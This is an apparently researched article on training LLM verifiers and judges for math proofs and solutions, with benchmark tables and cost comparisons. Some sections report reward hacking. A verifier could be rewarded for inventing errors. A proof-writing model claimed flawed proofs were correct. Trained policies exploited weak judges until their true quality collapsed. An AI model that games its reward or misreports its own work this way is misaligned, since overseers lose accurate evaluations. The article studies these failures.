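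For the 14-billion-parameter model and QwQ-32B-Preview, the researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, here one with 32 columns and one with 32 rows. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means training 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Training the 14-billion-parameter model took an hour and a half on one graphics processor. The two smaller models were small enough for the researchers to train all their weights.

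The table shows the scores on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench before and after fine-tuning, with the share of invalid verdicts in brackets.

| Model | OlympiadBench, before | After | Omni-MATH, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) | 5.4 (55.1%) | 75.7 (2.4%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) | 45.7 (20.9%) | 74.0 (1.4%) |
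| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) | 67.8 (18.6%) | 85.7 (2.3%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) | 55.5 (10.9%) | 73.2 (7.9%) |

Every model improved, and the smallest one gained about 70 points. The trained 14-billion-parameter model did much better than QwQ-32B-Preview, which had written all the checks it was trained on. This is possible because the filter kept only the checks in which QwQ had been right about every step.

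### How much of the gain comes from finishing?

After training, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 87.3 on OlympiadBench and 85.7 on Omni-MATH, gains of 14.5 and 17.9 points, and its invalid verdicts nearly disappeared. If its invalid verdicts before training had been right as often as its readable ones, it would have already scored 72.8 / (1 − 0.133), or about 84, on OlympiadBench and about 83 on Omni-MATH. On this rough estimate, at least three-quarters of the gain could have come from finishing the check and giving a readable verdict.

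The estimate is crude because the F1 score isn't a simple share of correct verdicts and invalid verdicts aren't a random sample. A judge probably fails to finish more often on solutions that are hard to check, so it would have been wrong more often on those even if it had finished. Finishing therefore probably contributes less than the calculation suggests.

The same calculation gives very different results for the smaller models. It raises the 7-billion-parameter model's scores only to about 55 and 58, compared with 73.4 and 74.0 after training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it gives about 10 and 12, compared with 76.3 and 75.7 after training, so finishing explains almost none of that gain. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored far below random guessing even on solutions where it gave a readable verdict, so it may have been giving nearly the same answer every time. If so,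 a large part of its improvement could have come from no longer doing that.

With its best prompt, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.7 and 76.6, so training added only about 9 or 10 points. Adjusting those scores for invalid verdicts in the same way gives about 94 and 93, higher than the trained model's scores. The adjusted scores shouldn't be taken at face value, for the reasons above, but they mean the published scores can't rule out that training mainly taught this model to finish and give a valid verdict.

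Some other evidence suggests that training does more than teach the model to complete a check. Both filters in the comparison of training data required a final label in a readable format, so both sets of examples showed the model how to complete a check. The verifier trained on checks that matched the human step labels was still much better, so the quality of the step judgments must have mattered. However, that experiment used the smallest model, which had the most to learn.

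QwQ-32B-Preview is further evidence. On OlympiadBench, its score rose from 50.6 to 73.1 after training even though its invalid verdicts rose from 7.9% to 15.1%, so more of its readable verdicts must have been right. Khalifa and colleagues found this model hard to train with LoRA. They think training all its weights would probably have fixed the invalid verdicts, but they lacked the computing power to try. A better prompt also produced much of the same gain.

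A study could isolate the effect of training on judgment by letting the untrained model retry whenever it failed to give a verdict, and comparing it with the trained model only after both had judged every solution. It could also fine-tune another copy of the untrained model on checks of the same length and format, but with step labels that were often wrong. If that copy improved nearly as much as the trained model, the gain would have come mainly from learning the format.

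### Rewarding correct verdicts

Fine-tuning on written checks trains a model to reproduce someone else's reasoning. Reinforcement learning lets the model write any chain of reasoning and rewards it for a correct verdict, so the training data needs correct verdicts but no written checks.

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a reasoning model this way at ByteDance. The model reads a problem and a solution, reasons at length, and ends with a 1 to mark the final answer correct or a 0 to mark it incorrect. The reward is +1 if this matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Shi and Jin used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which usually trains a second model to estimate the expected reward instead of averaging over a group of attempts.

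DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 16 solutions to each competition problem, and a program graded them by comparing their final answers with the known one. Shi and Jin removed every problem for which all 16 solutions were right or all were wrong. On those problems, a judge can earn the full reward by recognizing whether the problem is easy or hard, without looking for an error. Bulut found the same confusion in research on predicting a model's success. Leaving these problems in made the verifier less accurate, and the difference grew during training.

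Training raised Heimdall's accuracy at judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5% to 94.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, which had no such training, reached 80.9% on the same solutions. The 94.5% is somewhat inflated, since Shi and Jin used AIME 2024 to decide which version of the model to keep. On AIME 2025, which they didn't use for this, a majority vote over many checks levelled off at about 96%, compared with 97.5% on AIME 2024. They think the 2025 solutions are harder to judge, because o1-mini's accuracy also fell, to 75.3%.

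Heimdall overtook o1-mini in fewer than 20 training steps, while the length of its chains went up and down. Shi and Jin attribute this rapid improvement to a small change in the model's behavior. Later, accuracy rose slowly and the chains kept getting longer. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics in 20 steps, so the early improvement probably came from using abilities it already had, though the later improvement is harder to explain that way.

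Training shortened ThinkPRM's chains and lengthened Heimdall's. ThinkPRM's filter removed long checks, whereas Heimdall's reward did not penalize length. Both verifiers became more accurate, which suggests that length itself was not the problem with untrained judges. To be useful, the extra reasoning has to lead to a verdict and test something new. In one of Heimdall's chains, for example, the model checks a formula for the terms of a sequence by working through the derivation and then substituting particular values.

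Heimdall's checks also improved on voting over solutions, though this took a lot of computation. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the most common answer among many solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 70% of the time. Using Heimdall to choose the answer raised accuracy to 83.3%, a gain of four problems. This required 256 solutions to each problem and 64 checks of each solution, or 16,384 checks per problem.

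Because the labels come from final answers, Heimdall's training gave it no direct information about whether a solution's reasoning was sound. Shi and Jin still tested it on ten olympiad proofs, prompting it about every step. Experts found two of the proofs correct and eight flawed, and Heimdall agreed with them on nine of the ten. But rejecting every proof would have given eight correct judgments, so ten proofs are too few to show much.

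In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge that compares two responses. Their 22,000 training pairs needed no human ratings. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had the wrong final answer. For 17,000 requests that people had sent to a chatbot, the worse response came from a model that altered the request and answered the altered version, so its answer fit the original poorly. The judge saw each pair in both orders and was rewarded only if it picked the better response both times, which discouraged it from favoring a response because of its position.

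The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with three versions of each Llama model. The "reasoning" versions were trained on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but not specifically as judges. In PPE Correctness, the judge chooses between two answers to a question whose answer can be checked, so guessing would score 50%. In JudgeBench, a verdict counts only if the judge chooses correctly with the two answers shown in both orders.

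| Model | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 8B, reasoning version | 58.4% | 30.5% |
| J1 8B | 59.2% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7% | 48.6% |
| Llama 70B, reasoning version | 71.1% | 46.0% |
| J1 70B | 72.9% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5% | 68.9% |

On PPE Correctness, J1 70B scored 7.2 points higher than the ordinary Llama model but only 1.8 higher than the reasoning version, so general training in reasoning would have brought most of the improvement. On JudgeBench, the reasoning versions did slightly worse than the ordinary ones, while J1 did much better. One would expect this if the reward for consistent verdicts in both orders of the responses had worked. This benefit is specific to comparing two responses, since a single solution has no order to vary.

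Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of their judge that scores one response at a time. They used the same pairs and rewarded the judge whenever it gave the better response the higher score. This teaches it to rank responses, but the reward doesn't set the score at which a solution should count as correct.

### Why DeepSeekMath-V2 needed a second checker

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for complete proofs, where there is no final answer to compare. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had one of DeepSeek's own models write proofs. Mathematical experts gave a sample of the proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or missing details, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and then predict its score, with no reference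 solution. If the experts' score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(1 - |s' - s|)$$

The format reward, *R*<sub>format</sub>, is 1 if the output contains both a summary and a readable score, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 0 gets half the reward, and one that never finishes gets no reward.

This reward has a serious gap because it depends only on the score, not the reasons for it. Suppose the verifier gives the baker's solution a score of 0 on the grounds that 3 × 24 isn't 72. The score is right, so the verifier gets the full reward for reporting an error that doesn't exist. Training could then make it more likely to invent errors in proofs that look wrong. The report would mislead a reader, and a model that used it to fix the proof would change a correct step and leave the real mistake in place.

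Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, a second model that checks the verifier's report. Experts read the verifier's reports and scored how accurate they were, and the second model learned to predict these scores. It looks at whether each reported error is real and whether the errors justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

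*R*<sub>score</sub> is the term 1 − |*s′* − *s*| from the first formula. A report with the right score but an invented error would now receive no reward if the meta-verifier rated it 0.

With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The quality figures came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the increase may reflect reports tailored to the meta-verifier rather than better reports. New ratings from experts would have been a stronger test.

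The verifier then supplied the rewards for training a model to write proofs. When this model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended at first to claim that the proof was correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76% of the model's reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1, a worthless proof with a correct description of its flaws could earn 0.24, and a worthless proof that the model claimed was correct would earn nothing.

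With a great deal of computation, the finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Experts marked the final proofs. For each problem it fully solved, the chosen proof had passed all 64 of the system's own checks, which is good evidence that 64 unanimous approvals from this verifier are a useful sign that a proof is correct. But the results come from the whole system, including a proof-writing model that improved alongside the verifier, so they don't show how much more accurate the verifier is than the model it started from.

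### Labels without human graders

As the proof-writing model improved, experts needed more time to find its mistakes, so Shao and colleagues eventually used the verifier and meta-verifier to label new proofs. The verifier examines each proof many times. Whenever it reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses the report several times, and the report counts as valid if most of those assessments confirm it. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no report of a problem is valid, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded.

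This works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, and because many attempts can uncover errors that a single attempt usually misses. If the verifier detects a flaw in only 5% of its attempts, it has about a 96% chance of detecting it at least once in 64 independent attempts. Shao and colleagues relied entirely on this procedure in the last two rounds of training, and report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. However, if the verifier never detects the flaw in a proof, the procedure will label the proof correct, and the next version of the verifier will learn to accept that flaw.

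For problems with a known final answer, developers can also label each step as Math-Shepherd's developers did, by counting how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. This takes a lot of computation, since sampling eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution requires 80 in total. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that human labels are expensive but don't tie the verifier to one model.

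In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) also trained verifiers without known answers. They had Qwen2.5-14B write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and the larger Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times. For each solution, they took the majority verdict on every step and kept one check that matched all of those verdicts. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the resulting set of about 63,000 examples. The table shows the ProcessBench scores for a verifier that only labels each step and for one that also explains its labels.

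| How Qwen3-32B made the training data | Labels only | Labels with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, with the correct answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority verdict on each step over 16 checks | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Majority voting produced slightly better training data than giving the model the correct answer. This fits Khalifa and colleagues' finding about filters, since a final answer gives little information about which step is wrong. The verifier that wrote only labels did better than the one that wrote out its reasoning, which is the opposite of the result in GenRM. But when Rahman and colleagues used the two verifiers to provide rewards for training a model to solve problems, the one that reasoned gave better results.

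Both verifiers did better than GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which were not trained to verify. A more relevant comparison would be with Qwen3-32B, the general model that wrote the checks. If it judges as well as the verifiers do, the training has passed on a larger model's ability to smaller ones. Later checks would then cost less, but a user who can run Qwen3-32B would get no more accuracy from the verifiers.

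Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, removed even the larger model. They took solutions from PRM800K without their labels, and used the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step. The score for the idea that the first error is at step *j* is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

The first term is high if the model gives step *j* a low probability of being correct, and the others are high if it gives the earlier steps high probabilities. Suppose it gives the baker's three steps (0, 1 and 2) probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.6 of being correct. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. The probabilities for step 0 (0.05), step 2 (0.11) and no error (0.17) are lower, so step 1 gets the highest score.

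The researchers then had the model judge several solutions together, showing it the proposed labels for earlier solutions as it judged later ones. They trained a classifier, made from the same model, to propose the labels that got the highest joint score. Giving every solution the same label could also produce a high joint score, so they added a correction for this. On ProcessBench, the classifier was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the untrained model judging solutions one at a time.

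The untrained model in that comparison only gave probabilities for plus and minus signs, without writing any reasoning, so an untrained judge that wrote out its verification might have closed some of the gap. But the training used no human labels, known answers or stronger model, so the improvement must have come from making better use of judgments the model could already make. This supports the argument by Naik and colleagues that general models are better at checking solutions than they appear from a single prompt.

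It also suggests that a user who already gets good results from repeated votes could use a trained verifier to get a similar verdict in one call. The developer runs the votes once, to label the training data. Any mistake that the votes share will be in the labels too.

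## Do trained verifiers hold up on new problems and against stronger general models?

The case for training a verifier depends on whether its advantage over general models lasts. It might not last if training fits the verifier to one narrow task or teaches it to recognize what a rigorous proof looks like instead of how to find errors, or if the next general model does better with only a prompt.

### From mathematics to physics and code

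Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM on 1,000 checks, all of mathematical solutions. To test it on other subjects, they used it to choose among sampled answers to 86 physics questions from GPQA Diamond and sampled programs for 200 coding problems from LiveCodeBench. They compared it with a classifier made from the same base model and trained on all of PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat the classifier by 8% on physics and 4.5% on code, or about seven questions and nine coding problems.

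Part of the physics gap arises because the classifier's results dropped substantially when it had 32 answers to choose from. A second classifier, trained on a large number of mathematics labels, also did poorly on code. A classifier learns what a correct step looks like from its labels, whereas a model that writes out its check can also draw on what it already knows about physics or programming. This probably explains why ThinkPRM did better when the subject changed.

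However, both kinds of verifier in this comparison had been trained. The margins show that written checks carry over to new subjects better than step scores do, but not how much the fine-tuning on mathematics contributed. The prompted base model already had knowledge of physics and code, so anyone deciding whether to train a verifier needs the margin over that model.

The test also measures how well a verifier chooses among answers, not how often its verdicts are right. Training on 65,000 checks improved ThinkPRM's choices on MATH-500, but that isn't evidence of a gain on physics or code. More training on a single subject could even make a verifier worse at checking other subjects.

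### Checking answers against a key

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared trained verifiers with general judges on 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B answered the questions, and human experts decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. About 45% did. The verifiers were shown the reference answer and had to make the same decision.

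The table shows results for xVerify, a family of small verifiers trained to imitate GPT-4o's judgments, and for prompted Qwen2.5 models. "Accepted" means the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted.

| Verifier | Mathematics, accuracy | Accepted | Biology, accuracy | Accepted | All subjects, accuracy | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B, trained | 79.6% | 64.9% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 88.8% | 88.7% |
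| xVerify 9B, trained | 83.0% | 54.1% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 78.2% | 92.0% | 68.7% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 78.4% | 90.6% | 54.6% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 81.0% | 76.2% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 85.3% | 83.6% |

The trained verifiers were more accurate overall, but the largest of them rejected almost half of the correct mathematics answers, so using it to provide rewards would often penalize a model for being right. In biology, the general judges accepted too many wrong answers. Assuming that 45% of the biology answers were correct, as in the benchmark overall, Qwen2.5-14B accepted about 69% of the wrong ones, compared with 11% for the largest xVerify model. In physics, the prompted Qwen2.5-32B was the most accurate of all, at 95.4%.

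These figures come from a setting that limited verdicts to eight tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Under this limit, Qwen3, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and two of the trained verifiers gave no valid verdicts. The table therefore compares trained verifiers with older general models that had to answer at once. A verifier with half a billion parameters was right 88.8% of the time, so matching an answer to a key is evidently much easier than finding the error in a proof. But matching isn't trivial, since small models in particular still had considerable difficulty on a separate benchmark with the same name, *VerifyBench* (2025), which also supplies reference answers.

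Training a verifier on more varied data can make it less narrow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *CompassVerifier* for verifiers that compare a response with a reference answer. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite correct formulas in equivalent forms, to teach the verifier to accept them, and varied the wording of the instructions across more than 20 types of task. They also reviewed 5,000 judgments by hand and wrote training examples around the common mistakes. For instance, a verifier should normally accept an equivalent formula, but not if the question asked for a simplified expression.

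The CompassVerifier paper reports that its model outperformed earlier verifiers and general models across several subjects, but the test set favors that model. The researchers started with over 1.3 million responses and removed those on which three Qwen2.5 judges agreed. They then had DeepSeek-V3 judge the remaining responses with several prompts. They put the responses that got consistent verdicts in the training data and drew the test set mainly from the others, which people labeled. General judges will look worse on cases chosen because general judges disagreed about them. The test set also leaves out proofs and open-ended problems, so the result doesn't apply to checking without a reference answer.

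### Rigor or the look of rigor

When there is no reference, a verifier might learn to recognize the kind of proof that tends to be correct. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) showed how well this can work, using a rule that involves no mathematics. They tested it on the Open Proof Corpus, a large set of model-written proofs with human verdicts. The rule rejects a proof if the problem mentions a triangle, accepts any other proof if the text contains three hyphens in a row, and rejects the rest. It was right on 65.1% of the test proofs, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1.

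The rule works because language models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each problem and proof did even better, scoring 75.3% compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. A verifier trained on this corpus could raise its score by learning such cues.

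The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 3,000 proofs from the corpus, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. They tested it on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, few of which were correct. They used three prompts: a general one, the corpus's own, and the strict GIMO prompt, which Naik and colleagues also used.

They also tested it on solutions to 19 hard competition problems with known answers. Half of these solutions had the right answer, so a judge that guessed at random would be right about half the time. Every verdict in the table is a majority vote of five.

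| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Correct proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt, untrained | 99.9% | 18.3% | 74.9% | 58.2% |
| Corpus prompt, untrained | 100.0% | 22.9% | 67.4% | 60.4% |
| Strict prompt, untrained | 87.1% | 57.6% | 15.5% | 64.9% |
| Corpus prompt, trained | 94.6% | 54.0% | 17.2% | 62.6% |
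| Strict prompt, trained | 95.8% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 66.3% |

Training made the judge much less sensitive to its prompt. The share of accepted proofs that were correct differed by 35 points between the corpus prompt and the strict one before training, and by about 4 afterward.

Whether training improved the judge depends on which prompt the untrained model gets. With the corpus prompt, training raised F1, here the harmonic mean of the first two columns, from 37.2 to 68.8. But the untrained model scored 69.3 with the strict prompt, so changing the prompt helped as much as training. The trained model did slightly better on a second set of 429 proofs from ProofBench, scoring 69.7 against 65.5 for the untrained model with the best version of the strict prompt.

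The results on solutions with known answers give more reason for doubt. With the corpus prompt, training made the judge accept far fewer of these solutions, but the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, a difference within the variation between runs.

Because the set is evenly split, these figures also give the judge's balanced accuracy. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from about 44% to 10%, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from 67% to 17%, so balanced accuracy dropped from about 62% to 53%. Some of the new rejections may be justified, since a solution can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, but accepting a solution with a wrong answer is always an error.

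Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to notice missing justifications and to be stricter, without getting better at following the mathematics. Their results fit this explanation. But the training set was small and its labels were unreliable, and the researchers expect that improving the judge's mathematics would take more training on harder proofs. The experiment is only weaker evidence that training can't do more, but it is strong evidence that a judge can score higher on proofs by being stricter. DeepSeekMath-V2 tried to address this problem with a meta-verifier.

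### Verdicts as rewards

A verifier that performs well on a fixed test may still fail when its verdicts are used to train another model, because that model's outputs change in response. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as correct when training smaller judges and when evaluating the models those judges helped train. This gave them a consistent standard, but one based on a model's opinion rather than a human's.

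The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some were trained to give a score directly. Others were trained first to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. On 738 test cases, fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model to score directly raised its agreement with the gold standard from 42 to 88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. When the task was to compare two responses, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 85.0% to 94.8% with reasoning and from 79.8% to 90.0% without it.

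These comparisons use the same base model and show that training can bring a judge much closer to a chosen standard. Some of the benefit seems to come from judges finishing the check. After imitation training, 5–10% of the reasoning judges' outputs were still malformed, for instance because they repeated themselves or never stopped. Reinforcement learning cut this to under 1%, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement at that stage to better formatting.

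The researchers then used the judges to train three small general models, and the type of judge training mattered a great deal:

- **Judges that scored directly.** The models' rewards rose almost to the maximum, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually collapsed. Larger judges only delayed this.
- **An untrained Qwen3-4B with reasoning.** It soon gave high rewards too, but the models improved only a little by the gold standard.
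- **Judges that reasoned but had only reinforcement learning.** The result was the same kind of collapse as with direct scoring.
- **Judges that had first imitated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning.** The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions produced models that also scored highly with GPT-OSS-120B.

Even those high scores don't prove that the responses were better, because models can learn to exploit a judge's errors, including those of the judge used as the standard.

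The judges' test results did little to predict these differences. For Qwen3-4B, agreement with the gold standard was 85.9 with imitation and 85.1 without it, yet the models trained with the two judges turned out very different. Developers who want to use a verifier for rewards therefore have to test it in that role. Mathematics has an advantage because checking final answers can reveal some errors independently of the judge. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on such independent evidence.

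### What a verdict costs

Training a small judge to imitate a larger one can be worthwhile even if it brings no gain in accuracy, because rewards require so many verdicts. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a full training run took about 120 hours with 32 graphics processors reserved for the judge, or 3,840 processor-hours. The judge gave at least 1.2 million verdicts in that run, so each took at most about 11 seconds of processor time. Training the judge took no more than about 1,500 processor-hours, not counting the time GPT-OSS-120B spent producing the labels. For someone who needs only a few hundred verdicts, training a judge would take more processor time than it saved.

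A longer check also takes more compute. Among versions of Qwen3-8B trained to reason for different lengths, the one with the shortest reasoning averaged 43 tokens and reached an agreement of 79.9. Agreement rose to 86.0 with about 200 tokens and to 89.3 with about 980, so the last 3.3 points took nearly five times as many tokens.

Mahdavi and colleagues give token counts for checking proofs, which make it possible to compare a trained verifier with its base model and a larger general one. The first two judges in the table are versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The counts are for a single check, and each verdict took five checks.

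| Judge | F1, 204 proofs | Tokens per check | F1, 429 proofs | Tokens per check | Share of accepted solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained, strict prompt | 69.3 | 8,503 | 64.3 | 8,048 | 64.9% |
| Qwen3, trained, corpus prompt | 68.8 | 5,271 | 69.7 | 4,644 | 62.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained, corpus prompt | 63.1 | 16,807 | 76.0 | 12,650 | 86.2% |

The trained verifier used roughly 40% fewer tokens than its base model with the strict prompt, and about a third as many as GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better on the 429 proofs. On the 204 proofs, it had the lowest F1 of the three models with this prompt, although one version of the strict prompt raised its score to 69.6. The models differed more clearly on the solutions with known answers. Of the solutions GPT-OSS-120B accepted, 86% had the right answer, while the trained verifier's acceptances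 were much less reliable.

### Retraining for each new model

Trained verifiers usually beat prompted ones on the same base model, but a user who can switch models needs a comparison across models. On ProcessBench in 2024, the prompted Qwen2.5-72B outscored the much smaller fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the planted errors in 2026, the prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with experts more than Ospanov and colleagues' best fine-tuned grader did, though it also had the advantage of thinking and 16 attempts per proof.

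A developer can repeat the fine-tuning on a newer model, and this can take little compute, but it is hard to find labels accurate enough to improve a stronger model. Human verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus are an estimated 90.4% accurate, and GPT-OSS-120B, with a majority vote over eight checks, already agreed with 87.7% of the labels in the test set. A perfect judge would disagree with roughly one label in ten, so rewarding a strong model for matching the labels would sometimes teach it to repeat human mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore trained only the weaker Qwen model on this corpus. DeepSeek's automatic labeling of new proofs is one attempt to get past this limit.

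Waiting for a better general model also has limits. The same researchers had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model, at the two hardest problems from USAMO 2025. All the attempts contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, for an accuracy of 85%. Giving it a reference solution or taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix this.

### When is a model untrained?

Comparing trained verifiers with general models assumes that the general models haven't been trained to check solutions, but this is becoming less likely. Mahdavi and colleagues cite Kimi K2, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that judged its own responses against a set of criteria as part of its training. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a more specialized model that writes proofs and earns part of its reward for assessing them accurately.

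Developers have a reason to do more of this, because training a model to judge its own solutions can also make it better at solving problems, as in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. A company that wants a better solver might therefore include checking tasks in its general training, which would also help people who later prompt the model as a judge. Users of closed models usually can't find out whether the model was trained this way.

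"Untrained" is therefore a relative term. If a new general model beats a specialized verifier because its developer trained it on checking tasks, the result is a reason not to buy or build a separate verifier, but it also supports the claim that training improves checking. Comparing the two models' scores isn't enough to tell whether that training made the difference. The developer would have to train two versions of the general model, one with the checking tasks and one without, and compare them.
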